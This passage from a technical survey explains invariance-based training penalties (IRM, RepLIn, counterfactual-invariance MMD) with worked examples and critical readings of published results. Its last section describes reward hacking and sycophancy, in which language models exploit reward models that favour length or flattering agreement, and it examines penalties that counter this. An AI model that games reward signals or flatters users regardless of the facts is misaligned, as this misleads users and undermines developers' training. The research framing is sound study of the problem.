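Whether invariance across the training environments extends to new ones depends on how the environments are related. Almost any two training environments are enough for exact IRM if the variables have finitely many values and the environments' probabilities are analytic functions of some underlying quantity, such as the reliability of colour. An analytic function's behaviour over a small range determines it everywhere. If the probabilities are only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not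 be enough.

Sampling error causes a more practical problem. With three suitable environments and unlimited data, IRM finds the invariant model. But when Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might, the only model that satisfied the IRMv1 condition exactly was the one that always predicts zero. A moderate λ tolerates such noise, and in theory λ can grow with the sample size, but nobody had a principled way to choose it.

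#### Later variants

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes MRI, which reverses IRM's condition. IRM requires the average label for a given prediction to be the same in every environment, while MRI requires the average prediction for a given label to be the same. In the three-variable example, this forces b2 to zero whatever the variance of the new X2. But MRI would also reject the causal predictor if the variance of X1 changed between environments, because the average of X1 for a given Y would then change too.

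The experiments used two versions of Coloured MNIST. The table gives the better test loss from two ways of training each penalty.

| Model | Test loss, first version | Test loss, second version |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.44 | 0.73 |
| IRMv1 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| MRI | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Ideal model | 0.58 | 0.24 |

Assigning both classes a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69. IRMv1 therefore avoided the failure of ERM on the first version but did no better than guessing, and MRI was only slightly better.

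*Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) describes IRM in terms of total variation, a measure of how much a function changes. The IRM penalty is a squared measure of how much the risk changes as the classifier w changes. The paper replaces the square with the absolute value, which allows less smooth models, and adds a version for data without environment labels. It reports good results on simulated and real data, but leaves the choice of penalty weight and the collection of diverse environments to future work. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) continues this approach. A better-behaved penalty may well help with optimisation, but it cannot add environments that are missing from the data.

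### Invariant trees and rules

IRMv1 needs a gradient, which a decision tree doesn't have. *Invariant Random Forest* (2023) instead penalises unstable splits while the tree grows, both for single trees and for forests.

The three-variable example shows the effect of such a penalty. Suppose all variables are Gaussian and someone set X2 at random, with variance 3, in 10% of the training data. In the pooled data, splitting at zero reduces the squared error by 0.69 for X2 and 0.64 for X1, so an ordinary tree splits on X2 first. But the average of Y in the two groups is then about ±0.92 in normal operation and 0 under the intervention, whereas for a split on X1 it is ±0.80 in both environments. If we subtract λ times the squared difference between the environments' averages from each split's error reduction, the tree chooses X1 for any λ above 0.06.

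Unlike a linear model, a tree groups together many values of X1, such as all those above zero, and the group's average of Y depends on how those values are distributed. If an intervention raises the variance of X1 from 1 to 9, this average rises from 0.80 to 2.39, although the mechanism of Y has not changed. The penalty would then treat the true cause as unstable.

*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin et al., 2023) avoids this by assuming that the mechanism consists of yes-or-no rules. For example, a disease might occur when a patient has one mutation and lacks another, apart from random exceptions. The paper extends an existing algorithm that builds a list of such rules one at a time. The algorithm scores each rule by the number of negative cases it correctly removes, minus a constant times the number of positive cases it wrongly removes. The finished list is a tree with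 a single branch, where each rule sends some cases to a negative leaf and the rest to the next rule.

The causal version adds two statistical tests:

- It discards a rule if, among the cases that the rule would remove, the label still depends on the environment.
- It stops adding rules once the label no longer depends on the environment among the cases that remain.

Godon and colleagues prove that a list that fully meets both conditions uses all the direct causes of the label and none of its effects. They assume that the environment does not act on the label directly and that no effects cancel exactly and so hide a dependence. The list can still include features that are neither causes nor effects, but a pruning step removes them. The running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidate rules, whereas general non-linear versions of invariant causal prediction have to test every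 subset of the features.

These tests are strict conditions with no penalty weight to tune, but their reliability depends on the data in each leaf. Godon and colleagues use a 5% significance level, so each test of a valid rule has about a one-in-twenty chance of rejecting it. A more serious risk is that, in small leaves, the test may miss a real difference between environments. The algorithm then keeps a misleading rule or stops before it has found all the causes.

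## RepLIn: making representations independent on interventional data

IRMv1 and V-REx require only a label for which environment each training example came from. When one of the environments is an experiment, we usually also know which variable the experiment changed and what normally causes it. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distributional Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) uses this knowledge in a penalty called RepLIn (for "representation learning from interventional data"). A hard intervention makes a variable statistically independent of its causes, so RepLIn penalises dependence between the network's features for the changed variable and its features for the causes on interventional examples.

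### The Windmill dataset

Windmill has two binary variables, A and B. A causes B, and without intervention B always equals A. The network must predict both variables from a single point in the plane. B sets the point's distance from the centre, which is less than 1 for one value of B and between 1 and 2 for the other. A sets the angle by placing the point on one of two interleaved sets of four arms, like the blades of a windmill. The arms bend back and forth as they extend outwards, so it is hard to infer A from the angle without also using the distance.

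Without an intervention, a network can predict A either by learning the shape of the bent arms or by checking whether the point lies inside a circle of radius 1, which gives B and therefore A. The circle is a much simpler rule, but it fails when an intervention sets B by a coin flip, whereas the arms still determine A. By the published formulas, the arms never overlap, so a perfect classifier for A exists with or without the intervention.

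An ordinary network trained on data that was 1% interventional predicted A with 99.97% accuracy in normal operation and 58.56% accuracy when B was random. In the published code, A equals 1 in 60% of cases, so always guessing 1 would have been slightly more accurate.

A common remedy is resampling, which repeats the rare interventional examples during training. This raised accuracy under the intervention to 68.65% but lowered it in normal operation to 93.24%. Resampling gives interventional errors more weight, but the network still has to learn from a few hundred examples that distance no longer indicates A, whereas RepLIn's penalty supplies that information directly.

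### Measuring dependence

The network computes two lists of numbers from each input, F_A to predict A and F_B to predict B. RepLIn needs a measure of how strongly the two lists depend on each other. Correlation isn't enough because it can miss dependence. For example, a variable that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often has zero correlation with its square, although it determines the square completely.

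*Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) proposed the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which detects such cases. Two variables are independent exactly when every bounded continuous function of one is uncorrelated with every such function of the other (*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, 2021). HSIC builds on this fact by checking a very large family of functions at once, without listing them. For n examples of two variables U and V, the calculation has four steps.

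1. For every pair of examples, compute how similar their values of U are. The usual choice is exp(−distance²/(2·width²)), which is 1 for identical values and close to 0 for distant ones. The results form an n-by-n table K.
2. Do the same for V, which gives a table L.
3. Centre both tables, so that every row and every column averages zero.
4. Multiply the centred tables entry by entry, add up the products and divide by (n − 1)².

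In matrix notation this is

HSIC(U, V) = trace(K·H·L·H) / (n − 1)²

where H is the matrix that does the centring. The result is large if examples with similar values of U also tend to have similar values of V, and close to zero if the variables are independent.

HSIC has no fixed upper limit of 1, as *Linear cost mutual information estimation and independence test* (2025) points out, so its raw values are hard to compare. Sreekumar and Boddeti use a normalised version,

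NHSIC(U, V) = HSIC(U, V) / √(HSIC(U, U) · HSIC(V, V))

which lies between 0 and 1. For the variable with values −1, 0 and 1 and its square, it is about 0.26 with a width of 1. Normalising also closes a loophole. With plain HSIC, a network could lower the penalty by making all its features tiny and compensating with larger weights in the final classifier.

### Dependent features and lost accuracy

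Before designing the penalty, Sreekumar and Boddeti checked whether feature dependence has anything to do with the failure. They trained many networks on Windmill with resampling, varying the number of hidden layers from one to six, the number of units from 20 to 200, and the length of training. For each network they measured the NHSIC between F_A and F_B on interventional data, and the relative drop in accuracy,

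relative drop = (observational accuracy − interventional accuracy) / observational accuracy

The Spearman rank correlation between the two was 0.81, where 1 means the networks fall in the same order on both. It was 0.75 with a different measure of dependence, based on the most strongly correlated pair of functions.

Every network with a large drop had strongly dependent features, but some networks with dependent features had only a small drop. That could happen if the final classifier doesn't use the information about B in F_A. A correlation across trained networks also doesn't establish that making the features independent would prevent the drop, so Sreekumar and Boddeti analysed a linear case.

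### The linear case

Suppose that A and B each produce a noisy signal:

B = A in normal operation

X_A = A + noise

X_B = B + noise

A, both noises and the randomised B all have mean zero and variance 1, and the model must predict A from the two signals. In normal operation X_A and X_B are equally good measurements of A. Least squares gives both a weight of 1/3, with an error of 1/3, or 0.33. When somebody sets B at random, X_B has nothing to do with A, and the error becomes

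(2/3)² + (1/3)² + 2 · (1/3)² = 7/9, or 0.78

The first term comes from underestimating A, the second from the noise in X_A, and the third from X_B. A robust model ignores X_B and gives X_A a weight of 1/2, so its error is 0.50 in both situations.

If a share β of the training data is interventional and q = 1 − β, the least-squares weight on X_B is q/(4 − q²) and the weight on X_A is (2 − q²)/(4 − q²).

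| Model | Weight on X_A | Weight on X_B | Error, observational | Error, B at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, β = 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Least squares, β = 1% | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Least squares, β = 10% | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Least squares, β = 50% | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Robust model | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Sreekumar and Boddeti prove that least squares never reaches the robust model while any of the data are observational.

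In a linear system, it is enough to penalise the covariance between F_A and F_B on interventional data. Apart from solutions with useless features, two arrangements make this penalty zero. In the robust one, F_A uses only X_A and F_B uses only X_B. In the other, the signals are swapped, so the model predicts A from X_B and B from X_A, which works in normal operation but fails completely under the intervention. The prediction error therefore has to favour the robust arrangement.

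Their Proposition 1 gives an amount of interventional data that is enough for this. The swapped arrangement has the higher total training error if

β ≥ 1 − 1/|w|

and β ≥ the smaller of σ_A²/(2σ_B² + σ_A²) and σ_U²/(w_A²·w²·σ_A²)

where w is the strength of A's effect on B, w_A is the strength with which A appears in X_A, and σ_A², σ_B² and σ_U² are the variances of A, of the randomised B and of the noise in X_A. With every quantity equal to 1, the requirement is that a third of the data be interventional.

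That is far more than this example needs. The total error for A and B together is 2 − (1 − β)² with swapped signals and 1 with the robust arrangement, so the robust one has lower error for any β above zero. However, at β = 1% the difference is only 0.02, and an optimiser working with a finite sample could easily miss it. Sreekumar and Boddeti call their condition sufficient, not necessary. In 5,000 randomly generated linear systems, they found the robust arrangement had lower average error at every β, by a margin that shrank as β approached zero.

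### The full loss

For non-linear networks, RepLIn minimises

prediction loss + λ_dep · L_dep + λ_self · L_self

If A is the only cause of B, the two added terms are

L_dep = NHSIC(F_A, F_B), on interventional examples only

L_self = 1 − (NHSIC(F_A, A) + NHSIC(F_B, B)) / 4, on all examples

When there are several causes, L_dep contains one NHSIC term for each. It leaves out the observational examples because A and B depend on each other in that data, so good features for A and B will too.

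Useless features, such as random numbers, can easily satisfy an independence requirement. The self-dependence term, L_self, counters this by lowering the loss when the features for a variable contain information about that variable, even information that the prediction loss alone would not require. It measures this dependence with a simpler, linear kind of similarity, which gives a cautious estimate.

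The two terms partly oppose each other. In observational data, information about B is also information about A, so L_self can draw it into F_A, while L_dep removes it. To study the balance, Sreekumar and Boddeti tried 27,748 random settings of the two weights on a simulated linear problem. A and B each had ten components, and in the observational data B gave a cleaner measurement of A than A's own signal did, so training favoured using B to predict A.

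Raising λ_dep from 0.001 to 1, with λ_self fixed at 0.001, lowered the error under intervention only from 1.89 to 1.76. Each component of A has variance 1, so both models were worse than always predicting zero. Raising λ_self alone narrowed the gap between the interventional error and the error in normal operation, even with λ_dep close to zero, but it increased the error in normal operation. The best combination reached an interventional error of 0.4. Sreekumar and Boddeti calculated that a fully robust model would have reached 0.25, so the search did not find one, even though it was extensive and the interventional error was available.

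### The three-variable example

In the chain X1 → Y → X2, suppose that 1% of the training examples come from an experiment that sets X2 at random with variance 3. The model observes X2 directly, so X2 can serve as its own feature, and the prediction b1·X1 + b2·X2 can serve as the feature for Y. If we use the squared covariance as the dependence penalty, it equals 9·b2² under the intervention. With an observational share q, the weights are

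b2 = q / (3 + 9λ − q²) and b1 = 1 − q·b2

| λ, with 1% interventional data | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Error, observational | Error, X2 at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Without a penalty, half of the data had to be interventional to bring the last column down to 1.11. The penalty brings it below 1.11 with only 1% interventional data, because it averages over the interventional examples alone, so its strength does not depend on how rare they are. This calculation assumes there are enough interventional examples to measure the covariance accurately.

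The method depends on the intervention being hard. After a shift, X2 still responds to Y and so remains correlated with X1. A prediction uncorrelated with X2 therefore needs a negative weight on X2 to cancel the correlation. For a random shift of variance 1, b2 has to be −b1/4. If half the data are shifted and the penalty is very strong, the error is about 1.65 with or without the shift, compared with 1.0 for the causal predictor. A shift of variance 9 leaves less correlation to cancel, and the error is about 1.2.

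Sreekumar and Boddeti expect RepLIn to remain useful after imperfect interventions, which weaken a variable's dependence on its causes without removing it. In this example, it does so only if little dependence remains or the penalty is weak. The estimator of Berarducci and colleagues has the opposite problem. It finds the causal predictor when interventions shift both features, but overshoots when they set X2 at random. A user therefore needs to know which kind of intervention produced the data.

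### Results on Windmill

Sreekumar and Boddeti compared RepLIn, with and without resampling, to eight other methods. These include IRMv1, which treats the two kinds of data as two environments, and GroupDRO, which minimises the larger of the two environments' errors. The table shows the accuracy for A when B is random, in per cent, averaged over five training runs. Each column corresponds to a different share of interventional data in the training set.

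| Method | 50% | 30% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.87 | 69.86 | 62.78 | 59.52 | 60.15 |
| ERM, resampled | 73.70 | 71.19 | 73.62 | 71.03 | 70.20 |
| IRMv1 | 78.24 | 74.83 | 78.61 | 76.28 | 71.75 |
| GroupDRO | 80.10 | 80.96 | 80.35 | 77.40 | 71.86 |
| RepLIn | 87.94 | 87.76 | 83.23 | 73.63 | 67.52 |
| RepLIn, resampled | 88.46 | 88.05 | 87.91 | 86.38 | 78.41 |

Three more general-purpose methods (Fish, SAGM and DiWA) scored between about 73% and 80%, and a fourth, TEP, did about as well as guessing.

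The resampled version of RepLIn had the highest accuracy at every share. Its lead over the best competing method was about eight percentage points at 50% and 4.5 at 1%. Without resampling, RepLIn was less accurate than five of the eight methods at 5% and six at 1%, including resampled ERM. Sreekumar and Boddeti's claim that RepLIn beats every baseline at every share is therefore true only of the resampled version.

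Batch size may explain much of this. The networks trained on 40,000 examples in batches of 1,000, so when 1% of the examples are interventional, an ordinary batch contains only about ten of them for estimating the dependence. *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2019) notes that the error of the HSIC estimate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, and that the estimate has a bias of order 1/n. In the linear version, ten examples of two independent Gaussian variables have an average squared correlation of 0.11, so the penalty would respond largely to chance. Resampling puts more interventional examples in each batch, but at 1% the batches keep reusing the same 400 examples.

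The improvement did not reduce accuracy in normal operation, where resampled RepLIn predicted A correctly 95.5% to 95.9% of the time, compared with 94.1% to 94.8% for resampled ERM. Plain ERM reached 99.98% at a share of 1%, by relying on distance. In the linear case, robustness raises the observational error from 0.33 to 0.50 because X_B contains information about A that X_A lacks. In Windmill, the angle and distance together always identify A, so a sufficiently good network can ignore B without losing accuracy, and 88% is well below what is possible.

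The relative drop can mislead as a measure of success because it can be small when accuracy is low to begin with. At a share of 50%, GroupDRO's relative drop was only 0.02, compared with 0.07 for resampled RepLIn, but its accuracy in normal operation was only 82%.

Sreekumar and Boddeti also examined the features directly. If F_A carries no information about B, then once A is fixed, its distribution under the intervention should be the same for both values of B. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. At a share of 50%, the divergence averaged 0.48 for ERM, 0.37 for IRMv1 and 0.17 for RepLIn. The penalty therefore removed most, but not all, of the unwanted information.

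On this dataset, the ERM networks represented A with a single number, while RepLIn's networks used more than one because Sreekumar and Boddeti found it difficult to enforce independence with only one. Some of RepLIn's advantage could therefore come from its larger representation. The Jensen-Shannon results make it unlikely that this explains the whole advantage, but a comparison with equal networks would have settled the question.

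### A larger causal graph

A second simulation has five yes-or-no variables. A and B are independent coin flips, C and D depend on both of them, and E depends on B and C. Each variable passes through its own random neural network, and the outputs together form the model's input. The interventional data come from three experiments, each of which sets one of C, D or E at random. Sreekumar and Boddeti tested how well the model predicts A and B during each intervention, which gives six accuracies for each share.

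| Share of interventional data | A during interventions on C: ERM, resampled | A during interventions on C: RepLIn, resampled | Average gain from RepLIn, all six accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.71 | 95.37 | +12.2 points |
| 30% | 76.22 | 78.77 | +2.2 points |
| 10% | 73.97 | 72.15 | −0.9 points |
| 5% | 73.56 | 73.74 | −0.9 points |

The gain is very large when half the data are interventional, but it disappears when only 10% are. This is a serious limitation because Sreekumar and Boddeti recommend RepLIn especially for cases where the interventions can be anticipated but there are very few interventional examples. The results on Windmill support that recommendation, but those on the five-variable graph do not. One possible reason is that the three experiments divide the interventional data between them, so a total of 10% leaves only about 3% for each. Another is that the features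 must satisfy several independence conditions at once.

### Faces and online comments

Sreekumar and Boddeti also tested the method on real photographs and text, but created the causal relations themselves by choosing which examples to include. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and gender. To simulate smiling causing gender, they drew a value for smiling, then drew a gender with probabilities that depended on it, and picked a photograph with both labels. For the "interventional" data, they drew gender independently of smiling. They didn't alter any photographs, so the experiment tests whether a model still performs well when a correlation disappears, not whether it predicts the result of a physical intervention.

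The networks took features from a standard image model, trained on other photographs, as input. RepLIn and ERM both used resampling. The table gives their accuracies in per cent.

| Share of interventional data | ERM, observational | RepLIn, observational | ERM, interventional | RepLIn, interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.38 | 86.02 | 81.09 | 81.97 |
| 30% | 91.39 | 86.58 | 80.06 | 81.84 |
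| 10% | 90.57 | 87.67 | 76.63 | 78.56 |
| 5% | 91.82 | 89.83 | 73.42 | 75.77 |

Sreekumar and Boddeti emphasise that RepLIn's relative drop was four to seven percentage points lower than ERM's. Much of that difference comes from RepLIn's lower accuracy on observational data. At a share of 50%, the gap between observational and interventional accuracy was 6.2 points smaller with RepLIn than with ERM, because observational accuracy was 5.4 points lower and interventional accuracy was 0.9 points higher (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). The result at 5% is more favourable, as interventional accuracy was 2.4 points higher and observational accuracy 2.0 points lower. As on Windmill, models whose features were more dependent tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

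Heat maps show which regions each model relied on in photographs of smiling people that RepLIn classified correctly and ERM did not. RepLIn relied mostly on the area around the lips, while ERM relied on hair or a hat, which may reveal gender. The maps illustrate the intended difference, but they are weak evidence of how often it occurs because the photographs were chosen from cases where only RepLIn was right.

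The text experiment used CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity and for the groups they mention. In the observational sample, a comment was toxic exactly when it had the label "female". In the interventional sample, toxicity was independent of that label. The networks used features from the language model BERT.

| Share of interventional data | ERM, observational | RepLIn, observational | ERM, interventional | RepLIn, interventional |
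|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81.26 | 79.27 | 74.51 | 75.30 |
| 30% | 81.77 | 80.16 | 75.29 | 75.81 |
| 10% | 79.78 | 77.65 | 72.03 | 72.00 |
| 5% | 79.97 | 77.84 | 71.78 | 71.70 |
| 1% | 79.13 | 78.51 | 69.80 | 69.99 |

RepLIn raised accuracy under the intervention by less than one point at the 50% and 30% shares, and by essentially nothing at lower shares. It reduced observational accuracy by about two points at every share except 1%. The smaller relative drop at 10% and 5% therefore came entirely from worse observational accuracy.

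Fixed features may have limited RepLIn in both experiments, because it could only recombine what the image and language models had already extracted. If those features mix smiling with gender, no later layer can separate them completely. Training the whole network with the penalty might work better, but it would also give the network more ways to satisfy the penalty on a small interventional sample without learning a rule that generalizes.

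### What the user has to know

Training RepLIn requires a label on each interventional example, as well as the identity of the changed variable and a list of its causes. It also requires training labels for the changed variable, because RepLIn learns features for that variable as well as for its causes. The trained model runs without the intervention label, unlike the networks in the Causal Loss experiments.

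Sreekumar and Boddeti acknowledge that mistakes in this information could harm the method. If Y causes X2 but the user lists X2 as a cause of Y, the training omits an independence condition that it should have included. The opposite mistake can do more damage. If X2 causes Y but the user lists Y as a cause of X2, the two remain dependent when X2 is randomised, yet the penalty pushes the model to ignore X2, its best feature. The user can detect this second mistake by checking whether the recorded values of Y and X2 are independent in the interventional data, and should not apply the penalty if they aren't.

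Interventional data are also hard to obtain where experiments are dangerous, as in drug testing and autonomous driving. Sreekumar and Boddeti suggest generating the data with an accurate model of the system, but users seldom have one, which is also a problem for the Causal Loss. The next section describes penalties for text classifiers and reward models that do not need interventional data but rely on other assumptions.

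## Counterfactual-invariance penalties in text classifiers and reward models

RepLIn needs examples from an experiment. Text datasets rarely include any, because nobody assigns sentiments to product reviews at random. But analysts can often name an attribute that should not affect a prediction. For example, changing "Mexican food" to "Indian food" in a restaurant review should not change a model's rating of its sentiment. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of test into a training penalty. The penalty works with ordinary data from a single environment, as long as each example has a label for the attribute.

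Let Z be the attribute, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Each text exists in only one version, so a penalty can't directly measure violations of this equation. Veitch and colleagues instead worked out which statistical patterns an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data, and penalised departures from them.

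### Maximum mean discrepancy

The patterns are all statements that two groups of predictions have the same distribution. To measure how far apart two distributions are, Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It searches a large family of functions for the one whose average differs most between the groups, and that largest difference is the MMD. A similarity function k makes the search unnecessary, as it does for HSIC:

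MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b)

where a and a′ are independent draws from one group, and b and b′ from the other. If the groups have the same distribution, the terms cancel. With k(a, b) = a·b, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the group averages. For yes-or-no predictions, any other choice of k only multiplies this by a constant.

If the label Y and the attribute Z are both binary, two penalties are natural. The marginal penalty compares the predictions for Z = 0 with those for Z = 1. The conditional penalty makes the same comparison within the Y = 0 examples and within the Y = 1 examples, then adds the results.

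### Why the right penalty depends on causal direction

Sometimes the text causes the label. Readers decide whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the review influences its number of "helpful" votes. In other cases the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion of a film determines what the reviewer writes. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor f has these properties:

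- If the label causes the text, f is independent of Z given Y.
- If the text causes the label, and Y and Z are associated because of a hidden common cause, f is independent of Z.
- If the text causes the label, and the association comes from how somebody selected the examples, f is independent of Z given Y. This case also requires that the parts of the text influenced by Z add nothing useful about Y.

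An invariant predictor uses only the part of the text that Z does not influence. When the label Y causes the text, this part depends on Y, which is correlated with Z, so the predictions are also correlated with Z unless we hold Y fixed. In the case with a hidden common cause, this part is independent of Z, and holding Y fixed can make them dependent.

In an invented set of 100 online comments, 40 of the 50 that mention a particular group are toxic, as are 10 of the other 50. Suppose that commenters decide whether to be abusive before writing, so the label causes the text. A perfect classifier flags 80% of the comments that mention the group and 20% of the others, so the marginal penalty is (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36. The conditional penalty is 0, because the classifier flags every toxic comment and no harmless one, whether or not it mentions the group.

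| Classifier | Mistakes | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Flags every comment that mentions the group | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Flags 25 comments in each half, as accurately as possible | 30 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Never flags anything | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A classifier whose marginal penalty is zero must flag the same number of comments in each half, so it makes at least 30 mistakes, more than the crude rule of flagging every comment that mentions the group. As the last row shows, a constant prediction makes both penalties zero, so either penalty must be combined with the ordinary loss.

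The conditional penalty can be wrong in the same way. Suppose that half of all reviews are well written, whatever their sentiment, and that readers of some products write more positive reviews and also click "helpful" more often. Well-written reviews get helpful votes 100% of the time if they are positive and 60% if they are negative. Badly written reviews get them 40% of the time if they are positive and never if they are negative. A classifier that predicts "helpful" exactly when a review is well written ignores sentiment, and its marginal penalty is 0. But among the helpful reviews, 71% of the positive ones and all of the negative ones are well written, so its conditional penalty is 0.16.

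In fairness research, a prediction's independence from a protected attribute such as race is called demographic parity, and its independence from that attribute given the label is called equalised odds. The two standards usually conflict. Veitch and colleagues point out that counterfactual fairness implies one or the other, depending on the causal structure.

### The three-variable example

In the chain X1 → Y → X2, let X2 be the attribute that predictions should ignore. Neither of Veitch and colleagues' causal graphs has the label causing the attribute, as it does here, but the same reasoning applies because X1 and X2 are independent given Y. For the linear prediction b1·X1 + b2·X2, we can replace the MMD with the squared covariance between the prediction and X2. Before squaring, this covariance is b2 given Y and b1 + 3·b2 without conditioning on Y.

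With a penalty weight of λ, the conditional version gives the same weights as adding noise of variance λ to X2, so it approaches the causal predictor as λ grows, using only observational data. The marginal version approaches weights of 0.5 and −0.17. Its error is then 1.83 in normal operation and 1.33 when somebody sets X2 at random, while the causal predictor's error is 1.0 in both cases. As with data augmentation, the conditional penalty helps only if the user is right that X2 is irrelevant.

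### What a zero penalty leaves open

Even the right penalty tests only a consequence of invariance. Suppose that mentioning a group raises a classifier's score for half of all comments and lowers it by the same amount for the other half. The distributions of scores with and without the mention can still match, although every individual score depends on it. Veitch and colleagues regard this as an unavoidable limit of observational data.

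Their theorem on when invariance helps on new data covers shifts that change only the association between Y and Z, leaving the causal mechanisms and the overall frequency of each label the same. Under the conditions listed above, plus an additive effect where there is a hidden common cause, the invariant predictor with the lowest training error is also the best invariant predictor after the shift. It has the lowest worst-case error of all predictors if the parts of the text that Z influences carry no useful information about Y and no value of Z fully determines the label. Otherwise, invariance can discard information that would have been useful everywhere.

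### The original experiments

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on BERT in 2021. In one test, they gave each Amazon clothing review a random yes-or-no attribute and wrote it into the text by altering common words, such as changing "the" to "thexxxxx". The label was the review score, which causes the text and agreed with the attribute in 30% of the training examples. They then switched the attribute in each test review and counted how often the predicted label changed. The conditional penalty reduced the rate of changed predictions to 1.4%. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties made the model much less accurate.

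In a more natural test, Veitch and colleagues used a review's sentiment as the attribute and changed it by swapping positive and negative adjectives. Each penalty made the model less sensitive to these swaps when the penalty matched the causal direction. The marginal penalty made the model *more* sensitive when the task was to predict whether a product belonged to the "Clothing" category, which influences the text. Matching penalties also helped when the association between sentiment and label changed, though they slightly reduced accuracy on data like the training set. Without a penalty, the model that predicted helpfulness did worse than chance once the association had reversed strongly enough.

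Another experiment used sentence pairs, and the model had to decide whether one sentence contradicted the other. Pairs with a negation word such as "not" are contradictions unusually often, because people wrote the sentences to fit a required label. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst group of examples, while the marginal penalty did not help. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label.

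These results support the theory well, though swapping adjectives from a list is a crude way to change a review's sentiment. Sreekumar and Boddeti later tested RepLIn on toxic comments and found much smaller benefits.

### How reward models learn to favour length and agreement

The same problem affects chat models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to a prompt, and a reward model learns to score answers so that

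P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Length can predict people's preferences without causing them, since somebody who has more useful things to say often writes more. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates this with a regression that predicts preferences from an answer's length and a noisy measure of its content. In the simulation, length has no effect on preferences but shares a common cause with content, and the regression gives it a weight of about 0.53. Each extra unit of length then raises the score by about 0.53 even if the content stays the same.

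Training a language model against such a score acts like an intervention on length. Length and content varied together in the original answers, but the language model can add words without adding content, and if that raises the score, training will encourage it. The same applies to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users regardless of the facts. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) connects this exploitation of flawed scores, known as reward hacking, to models that are accurate on their training distribution but have identified the wrong causes.

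Annotators may also like long or flattering answers for their own sake. In that case the reward model has learned their preferences correctly, and a developer who adds a penalty is deciding that those preferences should not count.

### A penalty across bins of length

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied Veitch and colleagues' approach to reward models. They sort answers into bins by an unwanted attribute, such as length, and minimise

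preference loss + λ · Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′)

where the sum covers all pairs of bins. A conditional version makes the comparisons separately among preferred answers and among rejected ones. Wang and colleagues tested both on Llama-3 8B, a language model from 2024, by training a reward model and then training the language model against it.

To test sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in 20%. After training, they generated 50 answers to each test prompt and measured how often the phrase appeared.

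| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The theory predicts this order. Wang and colleagues placed the phrase according to which answer was preferred, so the label caused this part of the text. A reward model that scored every preferred answer 1 and every rejected answer 0 would have a marginal penalty of 0.36, the same as the perfect toxicity classifier.

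The size of the effect is less certain, because Wang and colleagues describe their measure in one place as counting prompts where *any* of the 50 answers contained the phrase, and in another as counting those where *all* of them did. The user in these prompts also always suggests the correct answer, so the test measures how often the model repeats a phrase and can't show whether it would stop agreeing with users who are wrong.

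Wang and colleagues also experimented on product and film reviews. In each dataset, they kept only the positive reviews among those that mentioned a certain concept, such as food, which created a shortcut from the concept to the label. The table averages their results over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept, and bias is how strongly the concept pushes the model toward one label.

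| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: marginal | Accuracy: conditional | Bias: ordinary | Bias: marginal | Bias: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty reduced bias most on all three datasets, but on IMDB it lowered accuracy to 57.6%, which is close to chance and leaves little room for bias. The large gains on Yelp are also a bit suspicious. Judging whether a restaurant review is positive should be easy for a model of this size, so an accuracy of 70% suggests that the ordinary training run went badly. Some of the improvement may come from more stable training.

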